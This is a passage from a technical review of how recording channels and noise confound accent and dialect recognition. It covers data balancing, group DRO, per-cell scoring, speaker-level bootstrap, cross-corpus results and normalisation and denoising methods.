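This is better than the 60 clips left after subsampling, but it overstates how well the method works. Everything the model learns about dialect A on the telephone still comes from ten clips, which carry 45% of that dialect's weight. The formula also does not account for the possibility that several clips come from one speaker.

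When recording conditions are balanced across dialects, a model no longer gains accuracy in training by treating the telephone channel itself as evidence of an accent. It can still detect the channel, which is useful because telephone lines shift vowels. A model trained on both accents over both channels can learn a different threshold for each channel.

### Empty cells

If dialect A had 99 studio clips and only one telephone clip, the telephone clip's weight would be 40.5, and the effective sample size would fall to about 21. With no telephone clips from dialect A, the formula would divide by zero. The team could still compare the dialects using 20 studio clips of each, but it would learn nothing about telling them apart on the telephone.

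If dialect B also had no studio clips, every studio clip would be dialect A and every telephone clip would be dialect B. The channel rule would then score 100% however the team weighted the data. Reweighting requires what statisticians call overlap, which means that each dialect occurs in each channel. Only new recordings or simulated channels can supply a missing combination of dialect and channel.

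Standard collections can lack recordings of some languages on some channels. The Mixer recordings used in *Joint PLDA for Simultaneous Modeling of Two Factors* (2018), a paper on speaker recognition, include English from both telephones and microphones, but other languages only from telephones. The paper describes discarding the telephone recordings of people without data in both English and another language, which brings the totals for the two channels closer together. The other languages still have no microphone recordings, so microphone audio would always indicate English.

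With more than two classes, some comparisons may be sound even if others are not. In the speech-health data of *Comparator Loss* (2025), people whose condition already affected their speech and people whose condition did not yet affect it came from the same voice-recording service, but the healthy group had different recording conditions. According to the paper, a model might identify healthy people from the recording, but this should have little effect on the comparison between the other two groups. A dialect team could likewise report results only for pairs of dialects that share channels.

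### Matching noise levels and other measurements

Noise level is continuous, so a team can divide it into ranges and balance the dialects within each, but wide ranges leave some of the difference in noise between dialects. Suppose the signal-to-noise ratio is normally distributed in both dialects with a standard deviation of 5 decibels, and averages 25 decibels for dialect A and 15 for dialect B. Among clips between 15 and 25 decibels, dialect A still averages 21.4 and dialect B 18.6.

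Pairing each clip with one of almost the same noise level removes this remainder. But even in a very large collection, the pairs can cover only the overlap of the two distributions, which is 2Φ(−1), or 32% of each dialect's clips. Weighting the clips instead keeps all of them, but a clip of dialect A at 10 decibels would get a weight of about 28.

Two clips with the same amount of noise may contain different kinds, such as traffic in one and a fan in the other. *Multiclass Speech Classification Under Noise Disparity* (2026) points out that completely matching the noise of C classes means matching every source and every combination of sources, which is 2^C − 1 conditions, or 31 for five dialects. The paper therefore adds noise to the clips instead of selecting among them.

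The best evidence on matching in speech comes from attempts to detect COVID-19 in the voice, though the confounds were mainly symptoms, age and recruitment rather than microphones. *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) analysed 37,018 submissions to a British study that recruited through a testing service and a random population survey. The testing service supplied 13,035 infected and 962 uninfected participants, and the survey supplied 164 infected and 22,857 uninfected. Recruitment route alone would therefore have predicted infection status correctly for 97% of them. Balancing infected and uninfected participants within each route, without matching on anything else, would keep only 2,252 submissions, or 6%.

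Pigoli and colleagues built a matched test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people in every combination of nine variables, including recruitment route, gender, ten-year age band and cough. This reduced the test set from 11,121 to 1,968. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random infected person above a random uninfected one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An audio-only classifier scored 0.80 with a random split and 0.60 on the matched set.

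After matching, the score of a classifier that used only the participants' details fell from 0.95 to 0.59. Perfect matching on all those details would have brought it to about 0.5, so some differences probably remained, perhaps in exact age or in symptoms outside the nine variables. These differences alone may explain the audio classifier's score of 0.60.

Matching the training data as well made little difference. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on voices from the same study. Its AUC was 0.846 with a random split and 0.619 on a matched test set. After training on 2,599 infected and 2,599 uninfected people matched in a similar way, the AUC was 0.635. On a matched set of people who had joined later, it fell slightly, from 0.621 to 0.604.

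Balancing the data therefore showed that the score was inflated, but it didn't produce a clearly better classifier. This may be because an infection has little effect on a voice beyond its obvious symptoms. Accents are easy to hear, so balanced training could help more with them, but these results cannot show how much.

### Training for the worst-performing group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, changes the objective instead of fixing the weights in advance. It treats each combination of dialect and channel as a group g and looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the highest average loss:

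min_θ max_g (average loss in group g)

During training, the method raises the weight of groups with a high loss. A model that relied on the channel would do badly on the 10 telephone clips of dialect A and the 20 studio clips of dialect B, so these two groups would soon have most of the weight. In the earlier two-cue calculation, the linear classifier with the best worst-group accuracy did not use the channel. But a group with no clips has no loss, so if each dialect had only its own channel, the shortcut would work in every group that exists and the method would not penalise it.

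The weights also depend on how difficult each group is. If telephone audio obscures consonants, both telephone groups may keep a high loss, and training may concentrate on them long after the association between channel and dialect has stopped mattering.

*CTC-DRO* (2025) adapts the method to speech recognition, but its groups are languages. No published study appears to have compared these methods on accents or dialects recorded through different channels. The direct comparisons come from images and text. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, used two image and two text datasets. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, used three text datasets in which the label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and reversed this ratio for testing. These are the average accuracies in the worst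 group:

| Training method | Idrissi and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5% | 57% |
| Subsampling | 78.8% | 65% |
| Reweighting (Idrissi) or repeating rare examples (Tan) | 78.4% | 64% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 57% |

Group DRO's lead in the first column comes from a single dataset of sentence pairs. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Tan and colleagues' experiment more closely resembles a channel shortcut, because the confound was the source of the text. In that experiment, group DRO did no better than ordinary training.

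Subsampling does surprisingly well even though it discards data. One reason is that large networks can cancel the effect of reweighting. A weight multiplies a clip's effect on training, which shrinks as the network becomes confident of the clip's label. Once a network has memorised the ten telephone clips of dialect A, a weight of 4.5 makes almost no difference, and the network can keep using the channel to classify the other clips. In a simulated example, Idrissi and colleagues found that reweighting worked only if they stopped training at the right moment. *Contextures* (2025) similarly warns that reweighting and group DRO overfit easily and usually need early stopping or much stronger regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the model can fit its training data.

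Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first. That seems sensible for a large collection, but in a small one it may discard most of a dialect's speakers, so weighting with early stopping could be better. They also found that group labels mattered most in the validation set, which researchers use to choose a model's settings. The three balancing methods scored 10 to 17 points lower when settings were chosen without those labels. A team that cannot identify the channel of every training clip should at least identify it for the validation clips.

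### Unmeasured differences and discarded speakers

Balancing works only on differences that someone has documented. Suppose the 60 clips left after subsampling include 20 studio clips of dialect A from one university and 20 of dialect B from another. A model that recognised the two studios' microphones would label all 40 correctly. If it also guessed half of the 20 telephone clips correctly, it would score 83%, close to the channel rule's score before balancing. A non-speech baseline trained on the balanced clips could reveal this shortcut.

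Coppock and colleagues checked their matched data for unmeasured differences by replacing each infected person's acoustic measurements with those of the most similar uninfected person. This should have removed any trace of the infection and reduced a simpler classifier's AUC to 0.5, the level of chance, but the AUC fell only from 0.60 to 0.55. They suspect confounders such as the recording environment, though they consider the result inconclusive.

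Equalising conditions by keeping only clean recordings can remove much more of one dialect than another. In the table, it would discard 10% of dialect A and 80% of dialect B. If the quality estimates for Arabic collections are roughly normally distributed, a minimum of 15 decibels would keep 92% of the Standard Arabic clips from Al Jazeera but only 12% of the Egyptian telephone clips in CALLHOME.

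A quality threshold also removes some speakers of a dialect more than others. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, reports that recordings of marginalised groups are more often made in echoing rooms or on poor equipment. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) gives the example of a collection in which speakers of low socioeconomic status are more likely to have noisy recordings. If poorer southerners have the broadest accents, the threshold would leave a milder version of southern speech. Recording some northerners under equally noisy conditions would balance the data without losing the poorer southerners.

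## Scoring accent recognition across recording conditions

Balancing the training clips changes what a model can learn, but labeling telephone clips as southern still raises accuracy on a test set taken from the original collection. To keep this rule from raising the score, a team needs to measure the accuracy the model would have if recording condition were unrelated to dialect.

In *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021) call data of this kind an "unconfounded distribution". The dialects are as common as before, but every dialect has the same mix of channels. Few collections are like this, though a team can still estimate the score from a confounded test set if it contains every dialect in every channel.

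### Averaging over dialects and channels

Call each combination of a dialect d and a channel r a cell, and write a(d, r) for the share of its clips that the model labels correctly. Give each channel a weight q(r) that is the same for every dialect, with the weights adding up to 1. The score for C dialects is then

score = (1/C) Σ_d Σ_r q(r) · a(d, r)

With equal weights, this is the plain average over the cells. Makar and colleagues instead weight each channel by its share of the whole dataset.

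A model that uses only the channel gives the same answer for every clip in a channel. It is right about one dialect there and wrong about all the others, so its average accuracy across the C dialects in that channel is 1/C, or chance level. The overall score is therefore also 1/C, however many channels there are and however they are weighted.

The table applies this to the 200 clips from the balancing example. The first model uses only the channel. The other two are invented models that use only pronunciation, one of which finds it harder to hear over the telephone:

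| | Clips | Channel only | Pronunciation | Pronunciation, weaker by telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect A, studio | 90 | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| Dialect A, telephone | 10 | 0% | 70% | 60% |
| Dialect B, studio | 20 | 0% | 70% | 80% |
| Dialect B, telephone | 80 | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| All clips pooled | 200 | 85% | 70% | 71% |
| Average over cells | | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Worst cell | | 0% | 70% | 60% |

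Pooled accuracy makes the channel rule look like the best of the three models, while the average over cells reduces it to guessing.

The worst cell is worth reporting because an average can hide a group that the model always gets wrong. A low value does not always indicate a shortcut, though. In the last column, the model does worse on both dialects over the telephone, as expected if the line obscures some of the evidence. In the first column, the model gets every telephone clip of dialect A wrong and every one of dialect B right. Readers can only tell these patterns apart if the team publishes every cell.

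Makar and colleagues prove that the best model for unconfounded data has the same expected loss however the channels are distributed among the labels. Their proof assumes that the evidence for the label can always be recovered from the input. A telephone line that removes most of the difference between *s* and *th* breaks this assumption, so even an ideal accent model may score better on some combinations of accent and channel than on others.

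A reasonable objection to averaging over cells is that test data should resemble the data the system will meet in use as closely as possible, as Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) advise in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*. If most southern callers really do have bad lines, a score that weights good and bad southern lines equally does not predict the share of calls that the system will get right. Publishing the score for each cell solves this too, since readers can weight the scores by the mix of callers they expect. The average over cells measures how well the model recognises accents apart from line quality.

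Ferrer and colleagues also warn against EER when a system has to give definite answers, because EER uses a threshold chosen on the test data. Suppose, for example, that a telephone line raises every clip's score for "Egyptian" by the same amount. The EER for telephone clips alone stays the same, since the threshold moves with the scores, but a deployed system with one fixed threshold would accept too many callers as Egyptian. It is safer to fix the threshold on separate development data and report false acceptances and false rejections for each channel.

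### How many speakers stand behind a score

Averaging over cells gives a less precise estimate than pooling the clips. If the true accuracy is 70% everywhere and all the clips are independent, the pooled accuracy of the 200 clips has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. The average over cells has a standard error of 4.8 points, because the ten telephone clips of dialect A count as much as the 90 studio clips. The accuracy of the worst cell is even less reliable. A model with a true accuracy of 70% will get five or fewer of the ten telephone clips right about 15% of the time.

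Clips from the same speaker make matters worse, because a model that misjudges one clip will often misjudge the others. With m clips per speaker and a correlation of ρ between their errors, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 30 clips and a correlation of only 0.1, the factor is 2.

*Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (Liu and Peng, 2019) tests resampling whole speakers, or other blocks of related utterances, on speech recognition errors. The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the resampled scores. In simulations with 30 utterances per block, nominal 95% intervals from resampling single utterances contained the true value only 69% of the time at a correlation of 0.1, and 41% at a correlation of 0.4. Resampling blocks gave about 95% in both cases. On two real test sets, the block intervals were about 1.5 and 2 times as wide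 as those from resampling single utterances.

Speech researchers now also use this method for other tasks. *How Much Prosody Does Your ASR Encoder Already Know* (2026) resamples whole speakers 1,000 times and counts an effect as present only if the resulting interval excludes zero.

For an average over cells, the team should resample speakers separately within each cell. If the same people used several channels, it should instead resample each speaker with all of their recordings. Neither approach can account for differences between speakers in a cell that has only one. If all ten telephone clips of dialect A came from the same caller, every resample would contain that caller, and the interval would leave out the differences between callers. The team should therefore report the number of speakers in each cell alongside its accuracy. When several speakers share a recording session, resampling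 sessions is safer.

### Holding out whole sources

Scoring by cell, like balancing, works only for recording conditions that someone has identified. Holding out whole sources gives some protection against conditions no one has identified. The team leaves one station or corpus out of the training data, tests on it, and repeats this for every source.

Each dialect needs at least two sources, since otherwise holding out a station also removes its dialect from the training data. A local station usually supplies only one dialect, so its score is the recall for that dialect. The team can average these recalls over each dialect's stations and then over dialects. Stations that share a network or relay each other's programmes have to be held out together.

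The sources used for the final score should also not be used to choose the model's settings. Ferrer and colleagues distinguish evaluating a method from evaluating a finished model. Retraining for every held-out source evaluates the method, because each round produces a different model. To measure how well one finished model works, a team has to test it on sources that were not used in its development.

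### German speakers on four microphones at once

In *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurement of how changing the microphone affects accent recognition. They used recordings of 500 speakers from a German corpus covering nine regions, including parts of Austria, Switzerland and northern Italy. They trained classifiers on embeddings from pretrained networks, with different speakers for training and testing. For the microphone test, they trained on each of four microphones and tested on all four, giving four matched and twelve mismatched combinations.

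The average UAR was lower with mismatched microphones, but still well above chance:

| Task | Chance | Same microphone | Different microphone | Share of margin above chance that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine regions | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 64% |
| Three regions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 77% |

The last column is the mismatched margin divided by the matched one. For nine regions, this is (0.27 − 0.11) / (0.36 − 0.11). Because the published scores have only two decimals, the true share could be from 61% to 67%. Perez-Toro and colleagues do not state which of their ten types of embedding produced these scores.

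The fall in score measures the effect of mismatch between the training and test microphones, not how much the model relied on a microphone shortcut. *RVG 1* (Burger and Schiel, 1998) describes recording every speaker simultaneously on a headset and three desktop microphones. Because all the regions have the same microphones, a model trained on one of them cannot use the microphone to tell Bavarians from Saxons.

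The 64% that remained may not all come from pronunciation, either. The speakers sat in different ordinary offices, with slamming doors, ringing phones and computer noise. If each region had its own office, a model could identify the region from the room. Changing the microphone does not change the room, so this shortcut could survive the microphone test and contribute to the 64%. *Revalidation RVG1* (Schiel and Louka, 2004) also confirms that the recordings of the first 36 speakers have a sampling rate of 11,025 hertz instead of 22,050. These recordings contain nothing above about 5,500 hertz, which would be a second clue if most of those speakers came from one region. Perez-Toro and colleagues did not train a classifier on the pauses, although doing so might have detected either problem.

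The four microphones may not have recorded exactly the same speakers. BAS's *Regional Variants of German 1*, the page of the Bavarian archive that distributes the corpus, lists 498 speakers for the low-quality recordings and 421 for the high-quality ones. Some regions also have very few speakers. South Franconian has only 13, so a test set with 30% of the speakers would include about four of them, yet the region counts for a ninth of the UAR.

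Most of the speakers have recordings from all four microphones, so the same corpus could be used to measure how strongly a model relies on the microphone as a shortcut. An experimenter could train a model on headset recordings from the northern regions and desktop recordings from the southern ones, then swap the microphones for the test. A control model would be trained on a random mix of both microphones in every region. Perez-Toro and colleagues did not run this experiment.

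### When people stop reading aloud

Changing the speaking style between training and testing lowered scores more than the microphone results would suggest. Using Whisper embeddings, Perez-Toro and colleagues obtained a nine-region UAR of 0.489 when they trained and tested on read speech, and 0.431 when they used spontaneous speech for both. A classifier trained on read speech and tested on spontaneous speech scored 0.11, which is chance, and one trained on spontaneous speech and tested on read speech scored 0.18.

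They also trained models to predict the speaker's home town. Whisper's median error rose from 148 kilometres within one style to 363 across styles. Across styles, it did worse than always guessing the average location, which gives an error of 242 kilometres.

Neither the amount of speech nor the use of shared sentences explains this gap. Matching the durations left the cross-style UAR near 0.11. Keeping test sentences out of the training data lowered the score on read speech from about 0.48 to 0.40, so familiar sentences had helped somewhat, but the score was still far above the cross-style result.

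Part of the explanation may be that the speakers changed their accents. The read material was mostly numbers, computer commands and prepared sentences. For the spontaneous part, Burger and Schiel asked the speakers to describe their week at work as if they were talking to someone from their home region, which encourages a broader dialect. The classifier therefore had to handle different words, a different speaking style and perhaps a stronger accent together.

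The UAR hardly fell across styles with embeddings from ECAPA, a network trained to tell speakers apart. It was about 0.25 within a style and 0.23 across styles. Perez-Toro and colleagues link this to how little such embeddings change when a person switches style. In their test, speaker embeddings could match a person's spontaneous speech to the same person's read speech about 99% of the time. But if both recordings came from one session in one office, the room's acoustics could have helped with the matching, and possibly with recognizing the regions too. Repeating the test with the two styles on different microphones would remove any help from a shared microphone, but not from a shared room.

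### From one English collection to others

Most researchers cannot record every speaker on several microphones, so they test on another collection of recordings. He and Beigi did this for their six non-native English accents, using DistilHuBERT, a compact pretrained speech network. They reproduced a public recipe that splits L2-ARCTIC by file, and it reached 99.76% accuracy on L2-ARCTIC but only 44.52% on clips from other collections.

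Speaker overlap accounts for some of the difference. In a separate comparison within L2-ARCTIC, accuracy was 100% with the file-level split and averaged 81.4% with speaker-disjoint splits. Recording conditions may also contribute to this drop. A file-level split lets the model recognise the room and microphone of each session as well as the voice, while a speaker-disjoint split removes all of these from the training data.

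He and Beigi then retrained the speaker-disjoint models with settings close to those of the public recipe. These are the accuracies in the four rounds, each of which tests on different L2-ARCTIC speakers:

| Round | L2-ARCTIC, new speakers | Other collections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.2% | 71.1% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 47.4% |
| 3 | 80.1% | 63.2% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 67.1% |
| Average | 80.3% | 62.2% |

The external score varied by 24 points between rounds, although only the choice of training speakers had changed. With three training speakers per accent, one unusual speaker can change the score substantially. The published percentages also imply that the external test contained only 76 clips, so each external score has a standard error of over 5 points even if every clip came from a different person.

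In the reverse experiment, models trained only on the other collections scored at least 94% on test clips from those collections, but under 17% on L2-ARCTIC, where guessing among six accents gives about 17%. He and Beigi suspect that the models had learned patterns specific to the sources. The external data were also severely imbalanced, so a model could have scored well on them by favouring the most common label. Reporting recall for each accent within each source would help separate these explanations.

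Adding a balanced set of British and Singaporean clips to the training data raised accuracy on another external test from 42% to 68% in one round. That test has eight labels, and the model trained without the added clips could output only six of them, so some of the improvement may come simply from the new model being able to output "British" or "Singaporean".

### Arabic dialects on unfamiliar recordings

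Sullivan, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2023) had reported a similar problem earlier for Arabic in *On the Robustness of Arabic Speech Dialect Identification*. They trained a model on ADI-17, a YouTube collection with 17 country dialects. The model's average F-score across dialects was 92% on new clips from ADI-17 and 80% on dialect broadcasts from the MGB-3 challenge.

The two figures are not directly comparable because the broadcasts have only four regional labels. The team had to merge the 17 countries into those regions, so confusing Jordanian with Palestinian no longer counted as an error. The score of a much simpler classifier, which only counted how often sound-like units occurred, rose from 51% to 68% between the same two tests. The main model's 12-point fall therefore probably understates how much the new recordings lowered its performance.

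The team then added Modern Standard Arabic to the training data, and the F-score on the dialect broadcasts dropped to 37%. Nearly all the Standard Arabic came from broadcasts, while all the dialect speech came from YouTube. Sullivan and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to treat broadcast sound as a sign of Standard Arabic, and so mislabelled dialect speakers on television.

A small check by a native speaker also fits this explanation. Among YouTube clips where the model's answer disagreed with the country in the search terms, the model failed to recognise 86% of those in Standard Arabic. But television news and YouTube also differ in topic and formality, and people on television often mix dialect with Standard Arabic. The paper does not report how many of the mislabelled broadcasts the model called Standard Arabic, which would be the most direct evidence.

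The model's lowest F-score, 5%, was on drama series in seven dialects, even though these came from YouTube, like its training data. Further training on a large and varied set of YouTube speech, labelled partly by the model, raised this to 43%. A new model trained on the enlarged set from the start reached 45%. Dramas differ from talk programmes in their sound engineering, but also in their scripts, acting and background music. There were only three series per dialect, so the results may also reflect quirks of the particular productions.

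Newer models have not removed the problem. *NADI 2026* (Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, 2026) reports a shared task in which teams had to identify dialects in newly collected recordings from 18 cities in six countries. The organisers told the teams only that the six countries were among the 20 labels in ADI-20, so that no team could rule out the other 14 in advance and get an easier task than a real user would face.

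The organisers' classifier, an ECAPA-TDNN trained on ADI-20, correctly classified 81.2% of clips from familiar sources and 28.7% of those from new sources. The best of the 12 teams reached 56.2%. Its system combined an acoustic model with classifiers that used automatic transcripts, as did three of the top five.

The previous year's results indicate that training on data similar to the evaluation set can change a score considerably. *ELYADATA & LIA at NADI 2025* (2025) describes the winning system, which scored 78.3% on the validation set before it was trained on any of that task's data. After training on the task's adaptation set, it scored 98.1% on the validation set but only 79.8% on the test set. The validation set was evidently much closer to the adaptation data than the test set was.

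The NADI organisers now think that a single unfamiliar test set may have been too difficult, and suggest measuring performance across several domains. An Arabic benchmark with four domains already does this. Separate scores for each domain would at least show whether a system fails everywhere or only on certain kinds of recording.

### Finding the cause of a cross-corpus drop

A fall from 81% to 29% is a good reason not to trust a classifier on new recordings, but it does not show how much of the fall was due to the channel. The new corpus differs in speakers, topics and styles as well as microphones, and its labels may be defined differently. Someone might be labelled Moroccan in one corpus because they appear in a video about Casablanca, and in another because they grew up there. If 20% of the labels in the new test set are wrong, even a perfect dialect recogniser will score only 80%.

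Comparing a model's cross-corpus score with its score on the same speech through a different channel would help show how much of the accuracy difference comes from the channel. For the first L2-ARCTIC round, a team could process the test clips to simulate the other collections' channels. If accuracy fell from 86% to 82%, the simulated channels would account for 4 points of the 15-point difference between the collections. The other 11 points could come from speakers, labels, topics, style or an aspect of the recordings that the simulation missed.

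In *Acoustic domain shift in spoken language identification*, Derrida, Duroselle and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of this kind for French, Spanish, German and Mandarin. They used four versions of the same test clips: the original, one with background conversation, one with simulated wind, and one with clipping and distortion. They trained a model on each condition, using equal amounts of speech in every language. The speech and labels were the same in every test condition, so only the added noise or distortion could explain a difference in a model's scores.

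A model trained on clean speech classified 95.3% of clean clips correctly and 73.6% of clips with wind noise. A model trained on clips with background conversation scored 61.1% on clips with wind noise, while one trained on wind noise scored 82.6% on clips with background conversation. Accuracy in one unfamiliar condition is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another, even when both consist of added noise.

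Each model was trained on a single noise condition for all four languages, so none could have learned to associate noise with language. The model trained on background conversation still lost 26 points when the noise changed to wind, which shows that a large drop can come entirely from a mismatch between training and test conditions.

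## Normalising and denoising recordings

A change of noise alone can lower a model's score by 26 points, so cleaning the recordings before a model processes them might help. Cleaning might also remove a shortcut, if it made studio and telephone recordings sound alike. In the recording equation y = h * x + n, mean normalisation deals with the filter h and denoising with the noise n, while resampling deals with differences in bandwidth.

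### Subtracting the average

Cepstral mean normalisation (CMN) uses the fact that, without noise or long echoes, a fixed filter adds the same constant to every slice of the log spectrum. The constant is also part of the average over the recording, m(f), so subtracting this average from each slice cancels it:

log |Y(k, f)|² − m(f) = log |X(k, f)|² − average of log |X(k, f)|²

A fixed recording channel adds a roughly constant offset to each cepstral coefficient. Cepstral mean normalisation (CMN) removes this offset by subtracting the coefficient's average over the recording. It takes little computation and often works well. In a test on spoken digits with added noise, *Environmental Robustness* reports that CMN raised the accuracy of a recogniser trained on clean speech from 58% to 71%. Dividing each coefficient by its standard deviation as well raised accuracy to 85%.

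Higher accuracy doesn't mean that the channel has gone, however. Once there is noise, the recording contains a sum, and the logarithm of a sum doesn't split into a speech term and a channel term. Take one frequency band and three slices, in which the speech has a power of 100, 10 and 1. Line A passes the speech unchanged, and line B cuts its power to a tenth. Each line then adds noise with a power of 1. After subtraction of the average, the levels in decibels are:

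| | Loud slice | Medium slice | Quiet slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either line, no noise | +10.0 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Line A, with noise | +8.9 | −0.7 | −8.1 |
| Line B, with noise | +5.8 | −1.6 | −4.2 |

Dividing by the standard deviation brings the two lines closer together, but the medium slice is still at −0.11 on line A and −0.38 on line B. A classifier can add up small differences like this over a thousand windows, which may be partly why CMN didn't hide the source of the Arabic telephone calls.

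Garner (2011), in *Cepstral normalisation and the signal to noise ratio spectrum*, works out what remains when speech and noise pass through the same microphone. The logarithm of the recorded power is then

log(recorded noise power) + log(1 + speech power / noise power)

For steady noise, the left-hand term is constant, so cepstral mean normalisation (CMN) removes it, along with the microphone's effect. The other term depends on the signal-to-noise ratio. CMN would therefore make two collections with different microphones but equally noisy rooms more alike, but a quiet collection and a noisy one would remain distinguishable.

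Pauses cause another problem, because the average usually includes them. Westphal, in *The Use of Cepstral Means in Conversational Speech Recognition*, shows that if speech fills a share α of the recording, subtracting the average leaves about α(n − h) in the pauses, where n is the noise level and h is the line's effect on speech, both in logarithmic units. Suppose that α is 0.8 and that two recordings have identical pauses, with noise at −30 decibels. The first recording's line passes speech at full strength (h = 0), and the second's weakens it by 10 decibels (h = −10). After CMN, the pauses are at −24 decibels in the first recording and −16 in the second, so they now differ according to the line.

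Computing the average from speech alone makes the normalised speech depend less on how much of the recording is silent. It lowered Westphal's word error rate from 49.2% to 42.5% on table-microphone recordings, but made no real difference on headset recordings like those used in training. With this method, the pauses contain n − h, so an accent classifier should not receive them.

CMN also removes the speaker's own average. This helps speech recognition by making speakers more alike, but it may also remove some of the accent. Suppose one vowel has 5 decibels more energy near 2,000 hertz in accent A than in accent B, and fills a tenth of each recording. The average for accent A is then 0.5 decibels higher. Subtracting the averages preserves most of the difference, since the vowel is still 4.5 decibels stronger in accent A and every other sound is 0.5 decibels weaker. But if speakers of accent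 A had 5 extra decibels at that frequency in every sound, perhaps because of a habitual tongue position, CMN would remove the difference entirely.

Cepstral mean normalisation (CMN) removes more speech information from short clips. *Environmental Robustness* gives the extreme example of a recording that contains only an *s*. The average is almost the same as the sound itself, so subtracting it leaves nearly nothing. The same would happen with any other steady fricative. For speech recognition, CMN does no harm in matched conditions if the recording has at least four seconds of speech. Accent recognition might need more, because a clip must contain enough different sounds that its average doesn't resemble the sound that marks the accent.

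### A common bandwidth

Cepstral mean normalisation (CMN) works by subtraction, so it cannot restore a frequency band that the telephone has removed. Above 4,000 hertz, an upsampled telephone file has only a faint, steady signal, which CMN shifts to about zero. In a studio file, the energy in that band still rises and falls with every *s* after CMN.

Upsampling cannot restore speech at the missing frequencies, so bandwidth has to be equalised by reducing it. The team measures the frequency range that each source covers, filters every file to the range that all the sources share, and saves everything at the same sampling rate. Resampling each file to the lowest rate that covers its own contents, as Saijo and colleagues did for speech enhancement, would preserve the differences between sources.

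The filter applied to all recordings should cut off slightly inside the telephone's frequency limits. If it weakens sound at 3,400 hertz by 3 decibels, a telephone file that had already lost 3 decibels there ends up 6 decibels down, while a studio file is only 3 down. Cutting off at 3,200 hertz would suppress more of the range where the telephone's roll-off makes the two files differ.

Filtering makes the studio recordings lose the same consonant detail as the telephone calls. It also leaves codec rounding and background noise within the shared band. In the Alzheimer's study, Liu and colleagues had converted all the audio from 44,100 to 16,000 samples a second, but the diagnosis could still be predicted almost perfectly from silence.

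### Spectral gating

A spectral gate is a separate noise gate for each frequency. *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings* (2026) sets out a version for animal sounds, and the widely used program noisereduce works in much the same way:

1. Split the recording into short windows and measure the strength of each frequency in each window.
2. For each frequency, compute the mean μ(f) and standard deviation σ(f) over time, either from a stretch of pure noise or from the whole recording.
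3. Set a threshold, τ(f) = μ(f) + z·σ(f), where a higher z removes more.
4. Make a mask with a 1 wherever the sound exceeds the threshold and a 0 elsewhere.
5. Smooth the mask over time and frequency.
6. Multiply the recording by the mask and convert it back into sound, using the original phases.

*High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023) used gating rather than spectral subtraction because gating produced fewer artefacts in initial tests. But on recordings of patients using a machine that helps them cough, *Can audio recordings be used to detect leaks and coughs* (2025) found that gating left too much background sound and spectral subtraction removed too much of the wanted sound.

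For accent data, the worst problem is that the same program with the same settings treats noisy and quiet recordings differently. Suppose that the noise at some frequency averages 20 decibels in the northern recordings and 30 in the southern ones, with a standard deviation of 5 in both. Setting the threshold one standard deviation above the mean (z = 1) puts it at 25 decibels for the northern recordings and 35 for the southern ones. If the noise levels are normally distributed, about 16% of the noise exceeds the threshold in each collection before smoothing. The noise that remains is 10 decibels stronger in the southern recordings, so it still identifies the source.

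An *h* at 30 decibels would pass the noise gate used on the northern recordings but not the one used on the southern recordings, so the southerners would appear to drop their *h*s. A model could learn this as a feature of southern pronunciation, and a test on the pauses would not reveal it.

Liu and colleagues report the best result for gating, with accuracy on silence falling to about the level of always giving the more common diagnosis. But they also scaled each file to a standard peak level and did not test the two steps separately. Scaling evens out the noise level in files that contain only silence, because the peak is noise, whereas the peak in a full recording is usually speech and scaling leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged. Part of the improvement might therefore not carry over to full recordings. Noise suppression had mixed effects in the other clinical collections.

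### Neural speech enhancement

Many neural enhancers also compute a mask, but they learn it from examples. Sibbern Frederiksen, Villalba and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of Single-Channel BLSTM Enhancement for Language Identification*, mixed telephone speech with noise at signal-to-noise ratios from −3 to 15 decibels, so that they had a version of every clip without the added noise. Their network receives the mel bands of the noisy clip and outputs a number M between 0 and 1 for each time and frequency. Training minimises the average of

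(M(k, f) · |Y(k, f)| − |X(k, f)|)²

where X is the speech before mixing. In use, the program multiplies the noisy spectrogram by M and, like a spectral gate, converts it back with the original phases.

The formula may explain why weak consonants are at risk of being deleted. Deleting an *h* with an amplitude of 1 adds 1 to the loss, while a 10% error on a vowel with an amplitude of 100 adds 10², or 100, so training can reduce the loss far more by correcting the vowel than by keeping the *h*.

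Tests by type of sound only partly fit this. *A Phoneme-Scale Assessment of Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (Monir, Magron and Serizel, 2024) examined three methods for hearing aids with several microphones. The methods had difficulty with plosives but substantially improved nasals and sibilants such as *s*. *Frequency-Weighted Training Losses for Phoneme-Level DNN-based Speech Enhancement* (2025) reported modest gains for plosives and fricatives from giving some frequencies more weight in training. Results also depend on the speaker. *Influence of Clean Speech Characteristics on Speech Enhancement Performance* (Hou and Kodrasi, 2025) found larger improvements for speech with strong, stable formants.

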